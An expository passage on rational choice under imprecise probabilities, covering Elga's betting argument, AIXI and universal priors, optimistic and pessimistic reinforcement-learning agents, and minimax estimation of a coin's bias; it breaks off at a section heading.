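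The defender of credal sets needs a rule that leaves Bet 2 optional when it is the only offer but forbids refusing both bets. Elga considers three candidates. On the narrowing proposal, refusing Bet 1 shrinks the person's range to 0.6–0.8, so they must then accept Bet 2. But by the same logic, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, even though their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. On the planning proposal, anyone who refuses Bet 1 must at the same time plan to take Bet 2, and must then take it. On the sequence proposal, each refusal is permissible but the sequence of two refusals is not.

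Elga uses the example of Sally, who cares only about money, to argue against the proposals based on planning and sequences. In one situation, she has just refused Bet 1. In the other, Bet 2 is the only bet anyone has offered her. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both, and so are the consequences of taking or refusing Bet 2. Elga concludes that the same choices must be rational for her in both situations, but under these proposals she may refuse Bet 2 only if she hasn't already refused Bet 1.

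Elga finds no other solution and concludes that rational probabilities are precise. He doesn't claim that the evidence always determines which precise probability to have.

### Looking ahead to Bet 2

Elga originally counted the worst-case rule among those that permit refusing both bets. Teddy Seidenfeld disputed this in correspondence, and Sahlin and Weirich also defended the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. Elga agrees with them in the errata.

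The calculation works backwards from Bet 2. Someone who holds Bet 1 will take Bet 2, because the two bets together pay a certain $5, while Bet 1 alone has a lower expectation of −$5. If they have refused Bet 1, they will also refuse Bet 2, because its lower expectation on its own is −$7.50 and refusing gives them $0. A person who foresees this is choosing between both bets and neither, so they take both.

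The lower expectation of the pair isn't the sum of the separate bets' lower expectations, −$5 and −$7.50, because the probabilities that are bad for one bet are good for the other. The separate figures therefore make the pair look worse than it is. Chandler raises the related objection that Elga values each bet as if the other didn't exist, even though the person knows about both.

Sally's case doesn't count against the worst-case rule either. Under this rule, she refuses Bet 2 if it is the only offer or if she has already refused Bet 1. If she already holds Bet 1, she takes Bet 2 because Bet 2 then removes a risk. Elga concedes that his argument doesn't refute the rule, but he mentions other drawbacks. For example, the rule can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information.

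Looking ahead doesn't fix a rule that leaves Bet 2 optional. Suppose someone who relies on E-admissibility has taken Bet 1. Taking Bet 2 as well is better if p is 0.8 ($5 against −$5), and refusing it is better if p is 0.1 ($12.50 against $5). E-admissibility permits both, so the person can't work out beforehand which they will do.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, thinks that people without precise probabilities are usually in this position, whichever rule a theorist writes down for them. Someone offered a 45-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day will waver, and whatever they decide, they could easily have decided the opposite with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets. She thinks such wavering is typical of imprecise probabilities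 and prevents people from predicting their own choices well enough to look ahead.

This is a good objection to the idea that ordinary people avoid refusing both bets because they follow the worst-case rule. It is weaker when applied to someone who deliberately follows the rule. Mahtani allows that a person could settle arbitrary choices by a fixed policy, and says only that wavering is typical.

Her point is also a problem for Elga, because almost everyone wavers over some bets. If having precise probabilities means betting consistently, then almost everyone is irrational in the same everyday sense in which refusing both bets is stupid. If it doesn't mean that, then having precise probabilities doesn't explain why sensible people would never refuse both bets.

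### Choosing a plan and sticking to it

Levi's answer to Walley suggests comparing whole plans. There are four:

| Plan | Expected gain | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | p is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Bet 1 only | 15 − 25p | −5 | 12.50 | p is below 0.4 |
| Bet 2 only | 25p − 10 | −7.50 | 10 | p is above 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

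All three tests discard only "neither", because taking both bets is better under every p. The person may choose any other plan. This fits the argument in Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions and that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

Suppose the person chooses "Bet 2 only" and refuses Bet 1. When Bet 2 arrives, its expectation still ranges from −$7.50 to $10, so nothing in their beliefs or desires requires them to follow the plan and take it. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of "resolute choice" reply that people who keep to their plans get more of what they want. Bewley's inertia would also keep the person to the plan, because refusing Bet 2 isn't better under every p, but Bewley regards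 inertia as rationally permitted, not required.

Mahtani finds that only two of the proposals Elga considered, planning and sequences, can allow for wavering. She imagines a bookie who offers two bets at ten o'clock, loses the betting slips and offers the same bets again five minutes later. Someone might take both bets at ten o'clock and refuse both at five past. Under the narrowing proposal, this is irrational, since taking the bets should have changed the person's beliefs. The planning proposal can allow it, because it doesn't require people to plan for lost slips. It requires consistency only in cases like Elga's, where the person knows that both bets are coming.

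In Sally's case, the disagreement is about whether a past choice can affect what is rational now when it changes nothing she cares about. Elga assumes that it can't. This assumption does Sally no harm if she has a precise probability, but if she has a credal set and a permissive rule, dropping it secures her $5. Mahtani leaves the question open and concludes that the argument has no easy solution.

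### Indeterminate permission

Susanna Rinard answers Elga by treating imprecise probabilities as a kind of vagueness, without appealing to past choices. Some people are clearly tall, some clearly aren't, and for others it may be indeterminate. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) compares the functions in a credal set to the acceptable ways of drawing the line between tall and not tall. Her later paper *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* extends the comparison to choice. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible under none. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts 2013) also answers Elga by appealing to vagueness.

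On this view, refusing Bet 1 is a mistake if p is below 0.6, and refusing Bet 2 is a mistake if p is above 0.4. A person who refuses both therefore makes at least one mistake whatever p is, although it is indeterminate which refusal was mistaken. Similarly, a row of people arranged by height has a shortest tall person wherever one draws the line for "tall", even if it is indeterminate who that is. The view also treats Sally's two situations alike, because in both it is indeterminate whether she may refuse Bet 2.

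This explains what is wrong with refusing both bets, and it does so without making the choice about Bet 2 depend on what happened to Bet 1. But it doesn't tell Sally what to do when Bet 2 arrives. Rinard replies that it is a mistake to expect a decision theory to classify every act as permissible or impermissible.

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr defends precise probabilities by arguing that unclear evidence makes it indeterminate what is required of a person's degrees of belief. On her view, the degrees themselves can still always be precise.

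Weirich (2021), in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, allows any act that maximises expected utility under some pair of a probability assignment and a utility assignment in the person's set, and argues that no consideration supports a stricter requirement. This rule is E-admissibility extended to people whose utilities are also unsettled. If the gains in Troffaes's table are taken as utilities, the rule still forbids option 5, which the worst-case rule selects. But if it applies to each of Elga's bets separately, it permits refusing both, and if it applies to plans, the person again needs a reason to carry the plan out.

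### When the set is wide

Another complaint is that permissive rules give too little guidance. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, the person may buy or refuse the $100 toothpaste ticket at any price from $10 to $80. The wider the range, the less the rule excludes. Jansen and colleagues note that if the credal set contains every distribution, any act is E-admissible unless another act is better in every state. (Levi's example shows that lotteries have to count here as well. Neither gamble is better than refusing in every state, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected gain of $5 in both.)

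Levi lets people use a further criterion to choose among the E-admissible options, such as the highest lower expectation. This gives more guidance, but the choice can depend on what else is available. In his example with wins of $55, the person takes one of the gambles when both are on offer, because refusing both isn't E-admissible. If one gamble is withdrawn, refusing becomes E-admissible and its lower expectation is higher than the remaining gamble's, so the person refuses. Levi accepts this because he doesn't think people with indeterminate probabilities must rank all their options in a single order.

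Jansen and colleagues propose measuring how much of the credal set makes each option best. In Troffaes's example, option 3 is best over a range of p about 0.27 wide, option 2 over 0.12 and option 1 over 0.03. Someone might choose option 3 on these grounds, but this treats ranges of equal width as equally important. If the evidence doesn't support a precise probability, it is unclear why it should support this equal weighting.

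The complaint matters most to people who care about the distant future. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues against always relying on precise probabilities and suggests that indeterminate beliefs might leave us clueless about our decisions' long-term effects. Some people go further and argue that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, shares *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* and rejects that conclusion because it relies on imprecise probabilities.

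Elga has conceded that his argument does not refute the worst-case rule, so it gives only limited support for precise probabilities. Even if he is right that probabilities should be precise, he leaves open that different precise probabilities may be reasonable on the same evidence. If 20% and 70% are both reasonable for the toothpaste, then one reasonable person should refuse the ticket at $45 and another should buy it.

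## AIXI: averaging over every computable environment

Even if rational probabilities are precise, an agent that averages still needs a prior. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed one for an agent that knows almost nothing about its environment. His agent, AIXI, gives some weight to every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on those with short programs, and then follows the averaging rule. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists study it as an ideal and as a test of how well averaging works when the candidate set is enormous.

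### The mixture

AIXI's candidate set M contains every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning that some program can produce estimates of each probability that rise towards the true value, without necessarily showing how close they are. The set includes every environment with exactly computable probabilities, and some others.

The prior weight of an environment ν is

w(ν) = 2^−K(ν),

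where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program gets about one in a billion. This is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The weighted sum of all the environments is the universal mixture

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν,

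and AIXI is a policy that maximises V(π, ξ). In what follows, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Ray Solomonoff had already used weights of this kind in the 1960s to predict sequences of symbols. The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. It was natural to hope for a similar result for AIXI.

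### What the average guarantees

Suppose the true environment μ is in M. Then ξ gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so events that are likely under μ can't keep surprising the agent. As the history h grows, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy π* converges to the truth with probability 1:

V(π*, ξ | h) − V(π*, μ | h) → 0.

The guarantee covers only the policy that AIXI follows. AIXI can learn what to expect from that policy and may never learn that another is better, just as someone who eats at the same restaurant every night may never learn that the one next door is better.

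AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Because every weight is positive, such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, but AIXI already has the highest possible.

In some smaller classes, averaging does much better. One is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the current state determines what can happen next and no mistake is permanent. If the agent looks further ahead as time passes, the averaging policy eventually performs as well as the best policy for the true environment.

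### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of universal machine can ruin AIXI. In their first example, an agent lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. They start with an ordinary machine U and build a new one, U′, whose programs begin with m extra bits, one for each step. U′ swaps actions 0 and 1 at every step whose bit is 1, then runs the rest of the program on the resulting actions.

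Programs get the same weight whatever their pattern of extra bits. So each program that rewards action 1 at the first step is matched by an equally weighted one that rewards action 0. The differences cancel out at every step, so under the resulting mixture nothing that happens during the agent's life depends on its actions. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

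U′ is an odd machine because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and someone would have to redesign it if the agent's lifetime grew. The next example doesn't require a limit on the agent's lifetime.

### The dogmatic prior

Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They then form a new mixture,

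ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, since every environment in M keeps a positive weight. (The weights in such a mixture may add up to less than 1.)

Suppose that the agent has followed π so far and has seen the history h. By Bayes' rule, the weight on ν is now

w(ν | h) = ½ν(h) / [½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)].

But ν and ξ give the same probability to any history in which the agent conforms, so ν(h) = ξ(h). These terms cancel, leaving

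w(ν | h) = 1 / (1 + ε).

Only deviating from π could provide evidence against ν, so the weight on ν doesn't change while the agent follows π. Deviating is worth 0 with weight 1/(1 + ε) and at most 1 with the remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε). Its expected value is therefore below ε, and the agent keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

If ε is 0.05, the weight on ν stays at about 95%, and a deviation is worth at most 0.048. AIXI will then stick to any computable policy that it expects to earn more than 5% of the maximum. One of Leike and Hutter's examples is a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would settle for this, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. (An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes the problem, because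 threats about the future don't affect it.)

This agent still satisfies Savage's axioms, so nothing in the "code of consistency" counts against it.

Requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and some reference machine would not rule out every contrived machine. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run ordinary programs, which is 5 bits when ε is 0.05. The translation in the other direction is also short if π and the reference machine are simple. Someone would still have to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

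The result also affects attempts to measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring a policy by its value under ξ, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent by definition. Leike and Hutter prove that if AIXI's prior comes from one machine and the scoring weights come from another, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine. They don't claim that everyday priors are dogmatic, and they call their own machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory test of which machines are natural.

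### Why Pareto optimality is no help

AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine, but every policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments this large. Suppose a rival policy were at least as good as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two must choose different actions after some history h′. The class includes an environment that reproduces h′ step by step, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

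This environment is computable even if π isn't, because h′ is finite and the environment's definition uses only one of π's actions. The rival does worse than π there, so it isn't at least as good as π in every environment. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and π has one against every possible rival. They need only finitely many states, so restricting M to finite-state environments would still leave every policy Pareto optimal.

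The averaging rule avoids this stalemate between policies because it gives small weights to the buddy environments of complicated policies. But the choice of weights then needs to be justified.

### AIXI stops exploring

A weaker requirement than good performance from the start is that the agent eventually learn to act well. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two forms of this requirement. Both use the gap between the value of the agent's policy from its current situation and the best value available from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero in every such environment, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

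Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was optimal in the weak sense. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau proved that it isn't, and that using any other fixed prior over this class doesn't make it optimal either. In some environments, AIXI eventually stops exploring and then never discovers better options that its past observations hadn't ruled out.

This failure is only partly due to AIXI's design. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments when the discount function is computable. Their proof starts with an environment where the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down" there. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a sufficiently long run of "down" unlocks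 a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers this reward. It gets at most 1/2, while always choosing "down" would be worth at least 3/4.

An agent can meet the weak standard if it discounts rewards by a constant factor at each step. Lattimore and Hutter's agent works through a list of deterministic environments and normally does what is best in the first one that fits its history. But at step k, with probability 1/k, it begins a burst of about log k random actions. The bursts become rare enough that the average loss they cause shrinks to zero, and long enough that the agent eventually finds any improvement it would otherwise keep missing. This agent isn't computable, and no deterministic computable agent can meet the weak standard. For any such agent, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for any action other than the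 one the agent's program would choose, and 0 otherwise.

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts as if that environment were the true one. They proved that, for any countable class of environments, the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value shrinks to zero. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, its average regret per step goes to zero.

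The assumption about recovery matters because an agent that enters a trap, where every action earns 0 forever, is optimal from then on. No policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this consequence of their definitions. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp, a version of AIXI with extra exploration, meets the weak standard only by taking actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. An agent that stops exploring because it expects a trap may be behaving sensibly, but with the dogmatic prior that expectation is not based on evidence.

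### Why the worst-case rule says nothing here

The worst-case rule would remove the need for weights, but it can't rank policies in this class. One computable environment gives a reward of 0 at every step, whatever the agent does. Rewards are never negative, so the lowest value of every policy is 0:

min V(π, μ) = 0 for every π.

If policies are judged by their worst case over all computable environments, good and bad policies tie, because one of those environments always gives a reward of 0. Waiting for evidence doesn't help. A positive reward rules out that environment, but another computable environment matches the history so far and gives 0 from then on.

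The regret rule isn't much better. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, recall an example with two environments and two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to heaven (the maximum reward forever) and the second to hell (the minimum reward forever), and in the other the effects are swapped. Every deterministic policy has a regret of 1 in one of the two, so the rule ranks all deterministic policies equally. Choosing by coin toss lowers the largest regret in this pair to 1/2. But M also contains environments where the agent reaches heaven only after ten particular choices in a row, and a coin-tossing agent misses heaven more than 99.9% of the time in at least one of them.

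The unanimity rule also works poorly when M is this large, for the same reason that the Gödel machine can prove so few rewrites useful. Any rule that does not weight the members of M must either start from a smaller set or discard most of M.

### An agent that acts on the best model

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, replace the average with a maximum. Their optimist starts with a finite set of environments. In the simplest version these are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction rules an environment out. The agent then repeats three steps:

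1. Among the environments that fit the history, it finds the one in which some policy can earn the most.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment.
3. If an observation or reward contradicts the environment, it discards it and chooses again.

If the true environment is in the set, this agent acts optimally from some time onwards. The set is finite, so contradictions must eventually stop. After the last one, the agent's chosen model correctly predicts everything that happens, including the rewards, so the agent earns what the model predicted. No remaining model predicted a higher reward under any policy, and the true environment is among the remaining models, so no policy could earn more in it. The chosen model may still be wrong about what would have happened under other policies, but this no longer reduces the agent's reward.

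The two also limit the number of mistakes. Let γ be the discount factor, and leave values unscaled, so that the maximum is 1/(1 − γ). In the 2015 version of the theorem, the agent falls short of the best available value by more than ε on at most

(|M| − 1) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps, where |M| is the number of models. With 11 models, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 (1% of the maximum), that is about 460 steps.

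In an example from the 2015 paper, an optimistic agent explores and an averaging agent does not. Six states lie in a row, and the agent starts at the left end, where it can stay and earn 0. The four middle states give −1 each. The right end gives +1 in one model and −1 in the other. Assume equal weights and γ = 0.9. If the right end gives +1, walking there and staying is worth about 3.1. If it gives −1, walking there and back is worth about −6.1. The average is −1.5, so an averaging agent stays at the left end and never learns which model is true. An optimistic agent walks to the right end and finds out, losing about 6.1 on the round trip if the right end gives −1.

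Random environments need a less strict test, because an observation may be unlikely under a model without being impossible. The optimistic agent drops a model when that model's probability for the history falls below z times the highest probability under any model. With 11 models and z = 0.001, there is at least a 99% chance that the agent never drops the true model, in which case the agent's shortfall shrinks to zero.

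The main limitation of optimism is that it requires a small set of models. If M contained every computable environment, some model would always fit the history and predict a reward of 1 forever, whatever the agent did next. The highest value would then be 1 for every policy, so optimism, like the worst-case rule, would give the agent no basis for choosing between them. Even for finite sets, the limit on mistakes grows in proportion to the number of models.

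Sunehag and Hutter reduce this burden by building environments out of "laws", each of which predicts only some features of the next observation. Twenty features, each fixed at 0 or 1, allow about a million environments, but 40 laws can describe them all. An observation that contradicts a law rules out every environment that uses it, so the limit on mistakes depends on the number of laws. The paper also extends the optimist to infinite classes by letting it add models gradually.

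An optimistic version of AIXI uses a finite set of universal mixtures, perhaps from several programming languages, and acts on whichever predicts the most reward. It approaches optimal behaviour if at least one mixture always predicts at least as much reward as the true environment can yield. This makes the choice of machine less critical, although nobody can check the condition without knowing the true environment.

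Optimists also bet differently from the people in Elga's argument. Sunehag and Hutter weaken the usual axioms of rational betting so that an agent must accept at least one side of any bet, and may accept both. With a probability of rain between 0.1 and 0.8, an optimist takes both of Elga's bets and gains $5. But suppose one bet loses $15 in rain and wins $10 otherwise, and a second wins $10 in rain and loses $15 otherwise. Each has a positive expected value at one end of the range, so an optimist who considers them one at a time takes both and loses $5 for certain. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent makes one choice at a time and that it learns about the world by accepting bets. Information can be worth paying for, but that doesn't justify taking two bets that together are certain to lose money and teach the agent nothing useful.

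Optimism can also be dangerous. In the example with heaven and hell, the optimist picks one of the actions that might lead to heaven, and may end up in hell. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that a pessimist could first rule out every action that leads to disaster under some model, leaving the optimist to choose among the rest. In this example, however, the pessimist would rule out both actions. Sunehag and Hutter say that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in environments this general.

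### An agent that fears the worst of the likely models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use weights to make the worst-case rule workable. Their agent keeps the models with the highest posterior weights until together they hold more than a share β of the total. It then maximises the lowest value over those models. If four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, an agent with β = 0.8 considers the first two and an agent with β = 0.95 considers the first three. A model that predicts disaster whatever the agent does has no influence unless it is probable enough to be kept.

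A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. At each step the agent samples one model of the environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and uses them to calculate the value of following the mentor. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers whenever the pessimistic value is 0, which means that each policy has value 0 under at least one model the agent has kept.

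With probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be an environment that is identical to the true one until E happens and pays 0 forever afterwards. Until then, μ and μ_E predict the same things, so the ratio of their weights never changes. This is how the dogmatic prior works too, but here it protects against accidents. If μ_E is among the models the agent has kept, any policy that brings about E immediately has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent will choose something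 else or ask the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that

P(the agent itself ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. The designer doesn't have to describe E or recognise it. It is enough that M contains μ_E, which holds if checking for E doesn't take too much computation.

Keeping the risk low requires a very high β. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, for example, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because the weight on the true environment, and therefore on μ_E, would probably rise before the agent took over.

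The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid an unprecedented cure. The mentor can still cause E, so the protection is limited by the mentor's judgement. The proofs also assume that the true environment is in M and that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive minimum. Nobody knows how to do the calculations efficiently for a general class, and the performance results don't bound how long the agent will take to match the mentor.

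### Hypotheses that stop making predictions

Some of the hypotheses in AIXI's mixture come from programs that may at some point run forever without producing another observation. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so the mixture has to include them. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is called the semimeasure loss. For example, if only two observations are possible and a hypothesis gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the loss is 0.2.

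The missing 0.2 is usually interpreted as the probability that the agent dies and receives no further rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter propose another interpretation, in which the world carries on but the hypothesis gives no information about how. The hypothesis then describes a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least the probability the hypothesis gives it. The missing 0.2 can be divided between the two observations in any way.

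To calculate an expected utility from such a hypothesis, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility f that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db.

The formula adds up, over all levels b, the probability that the hypothesis guarantees for a utility of at least b. Suppose the first observation above is worth 10 and the second 4. Both observations provide a utility of at least 4, so that much is certain, and the levels from 0 to 4 contribute 4 × 1. The levels from 4 to 10 contribute 6 × 0.5. The total is 7, which equals the ordinary expectation 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 with the missing 0.2 assigned to the worse observation.

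For the hypotheses in AIXI's class, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set. An agent that uses the integral therefore combines two of the rules, averaging over hypotheses where they make predictions and assuming the worst where they don't.

Whether the missing probability means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions, 1 and 2, which pay rewards of 1 and 2. Whenever the agent chooses action 2, there is a chance of 1/2 that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is discounted by a factor of 2⁻ᵗ, and values are unscaled. Under the death interpretation, always choosing action 1 is worth

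1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Always choosing action 2 gives the agent a probability of 2⁻ᵗ of receiving the reward at step t, so it is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent should play safe, but the only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst that can follow a missing prediction is therefore a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 then guarantees at least 1 per step, which contributes 1 to the total value, and gives an extra 1 at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, which contributes 1/3. The Choquet value is 4/3, and the agent should choose action 2.

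Now subtract 1 from both rewards, which ought to make no difference to an agent that never dies.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Interpretation | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Death | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Ignorance | 0 | 1/3 |

Under the death interpretation, the subtraction reverses the agent's choice, because the safe action now gives a reward of 0, which is no better than death. If all rewards are negative, such an agent may even seek death. Under the ignorance interpretation, the subtraction lowers both values by 1 and the choice stays the same. The two interpretations agree whenever 0 is the lowest possible reward, since the worst continuation is then a string of zeros, which is worth the same as death. The ignorance interpretation therefore depends on which rewards are listed as possible.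 If 0 were on the list in the original environment, even though neither action ever gives it, the Choquet value of always choosing action 2 would drop from 4/3 to 2/3.

The Choquet integral is also slightly easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter consider continuous utility functions, which roughly means that the distant future matters less and less. If the utility function and the hypothesis are both lower semicomputable, so is the highest Choquet value that any policy can achieve, meaning a program can approach it from below. Under the death interpretation, this fails for some utility functions, such as a sum of rewards that may be negative. The practical gain is small because AIXI remains uncomputable, and earlier methods for approximating it only needed estimates to converge eventually, even if they rise and fall on the way.

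Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a hypothesis tends to stop making predictions when the agent is in mortal danger, which weakens the case for the death interpretation. They also admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. One alternative, due to Solomonoff, is to ignore the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add to 1. In the perilous environment, the rescaled agent would expect the reward of 2 every time and choose action 2.

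## Estimating a coin's bias: how worst-case choice implies a prior

The worst-case rule can't rank policies when the candidate set contains every computable environment, but with a smaller set it often gives a definite answer. That answer tends to be the one the averaging rule would give with some prior. The statistician Abraham Wald showed this in the general theory of decisions from data that he developed between 1939 and 1950. A simple example is estimating a coin's bias.

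### Two estimates

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, which may be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees n independent tosses, X of them heads, and must give an estimate d of p. Its loss is (d − p)². Each value of p is one environment in M, and a policy is a rule that gives an estimate for every possible X.

Wald calls the expected loss of an estimation rule its risk, whereas economists use "risk" for known probabilities. The worst-case rule selects the estimation rule whose highest risk over M is lowest, which statisticians call *minimax*. An agent that knew p could state it and lose nothing, so an estimation rule's risk is also its regret. The worst-case rule and the regret rule therefore make the same selection in this problem.

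The obvious estimate is the observed frequency, X/n. It is right on average, so its risk is just its variance:

p(1 − p) / n.

This is highest for a fair coin, where it equals 1/(4n).

Another approach is to pretend that there were a extra heads and a extra tails, which gives the estimate (X + a)/(n + 2a). Its risk is its variance plus the square of its bias, where the bias is the difference between its average value and p:

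variance: np(1 − p) / (n + 2a)²

bias: a(1 − 2p) / (n + 2a).

Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the two parts add up to

[a² + (n − 4a²) p(1 − p)] / (n + 2a)².

If a = √n/2, the term containing p vanishes. The estimate is then (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its risk is 1/(4(√n + 1)²) for every coin. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, derived minimax estimates for several problems with squared error. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, credits them with this estimate and adds that H. Rubin had found it earlier.

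With 100 tosses, the constant-risk estimate has a risk of 1/484, or about 0.00207, while the risk of X/n can reach 0.0025. But X/n has lower risk whenever p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. If p is 0.1, the constant-risk estimate has more than twice the risk of X/n. After 10 heads in 100 tosses, X/n gives 0.10 and the constant-risk estimate gives 15/110, or about 0.14.

The advantage also shrinks as the number of tosses grows. With 10,000 tosses, the constant-risk estimate lowers the highest risk by only 2%, and it has lower risk than X/n only if p is between about 0.43 and 0.57.

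### The prior that gives the same estimate

Under squared error, an averaging agent's best estimate is the mean of its distribution for p after seeing the tosses. A convenient family of priors is Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

After X heads and n − X tails, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + X, b + n − X) posterior, whose mean is (X + a)/(n + a + b). When a = b = √n/2, this mean is the constant-risk estimate.

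This match also proves that the estimate is minimax (Hoff 2013, *Minimax estimation*). Any other rule's highest risk is at least as large as its average risk under the Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior. That average is at least as large as the constant-risk estimate's average, because no rule has a lower average under this prior. The constant-risk estimate's risk is always 1/(4(√n + 1)²), so its average is too, and no rule can have a highest risk below that value.

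A prior is *least favourable* if no other prior gives the agent a higher minimum average risk. For 100 tosses, Beta(5, 5) is least favourable, with a minimum average risk of 1/484. The minimum is 1/612 under a uniform prior, and zero under a prior that makes the coin certainly fair, because the agent can then answer 0.5. Beta(5, 5) gives more weight to nearly fair coins, whose tosses vary most, but it leaves enough uncertainty about the bias that the agent can't ignore the tosses.

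Other priors are least favourable too. Hoff points out that the averaging agent's estimate depends only on the first n + 1 moments of its prior (the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ⁺¹), so any prior that shares these moments with Beta(√n/2, √n/2) gives the same estimate.

### The minimax theorem

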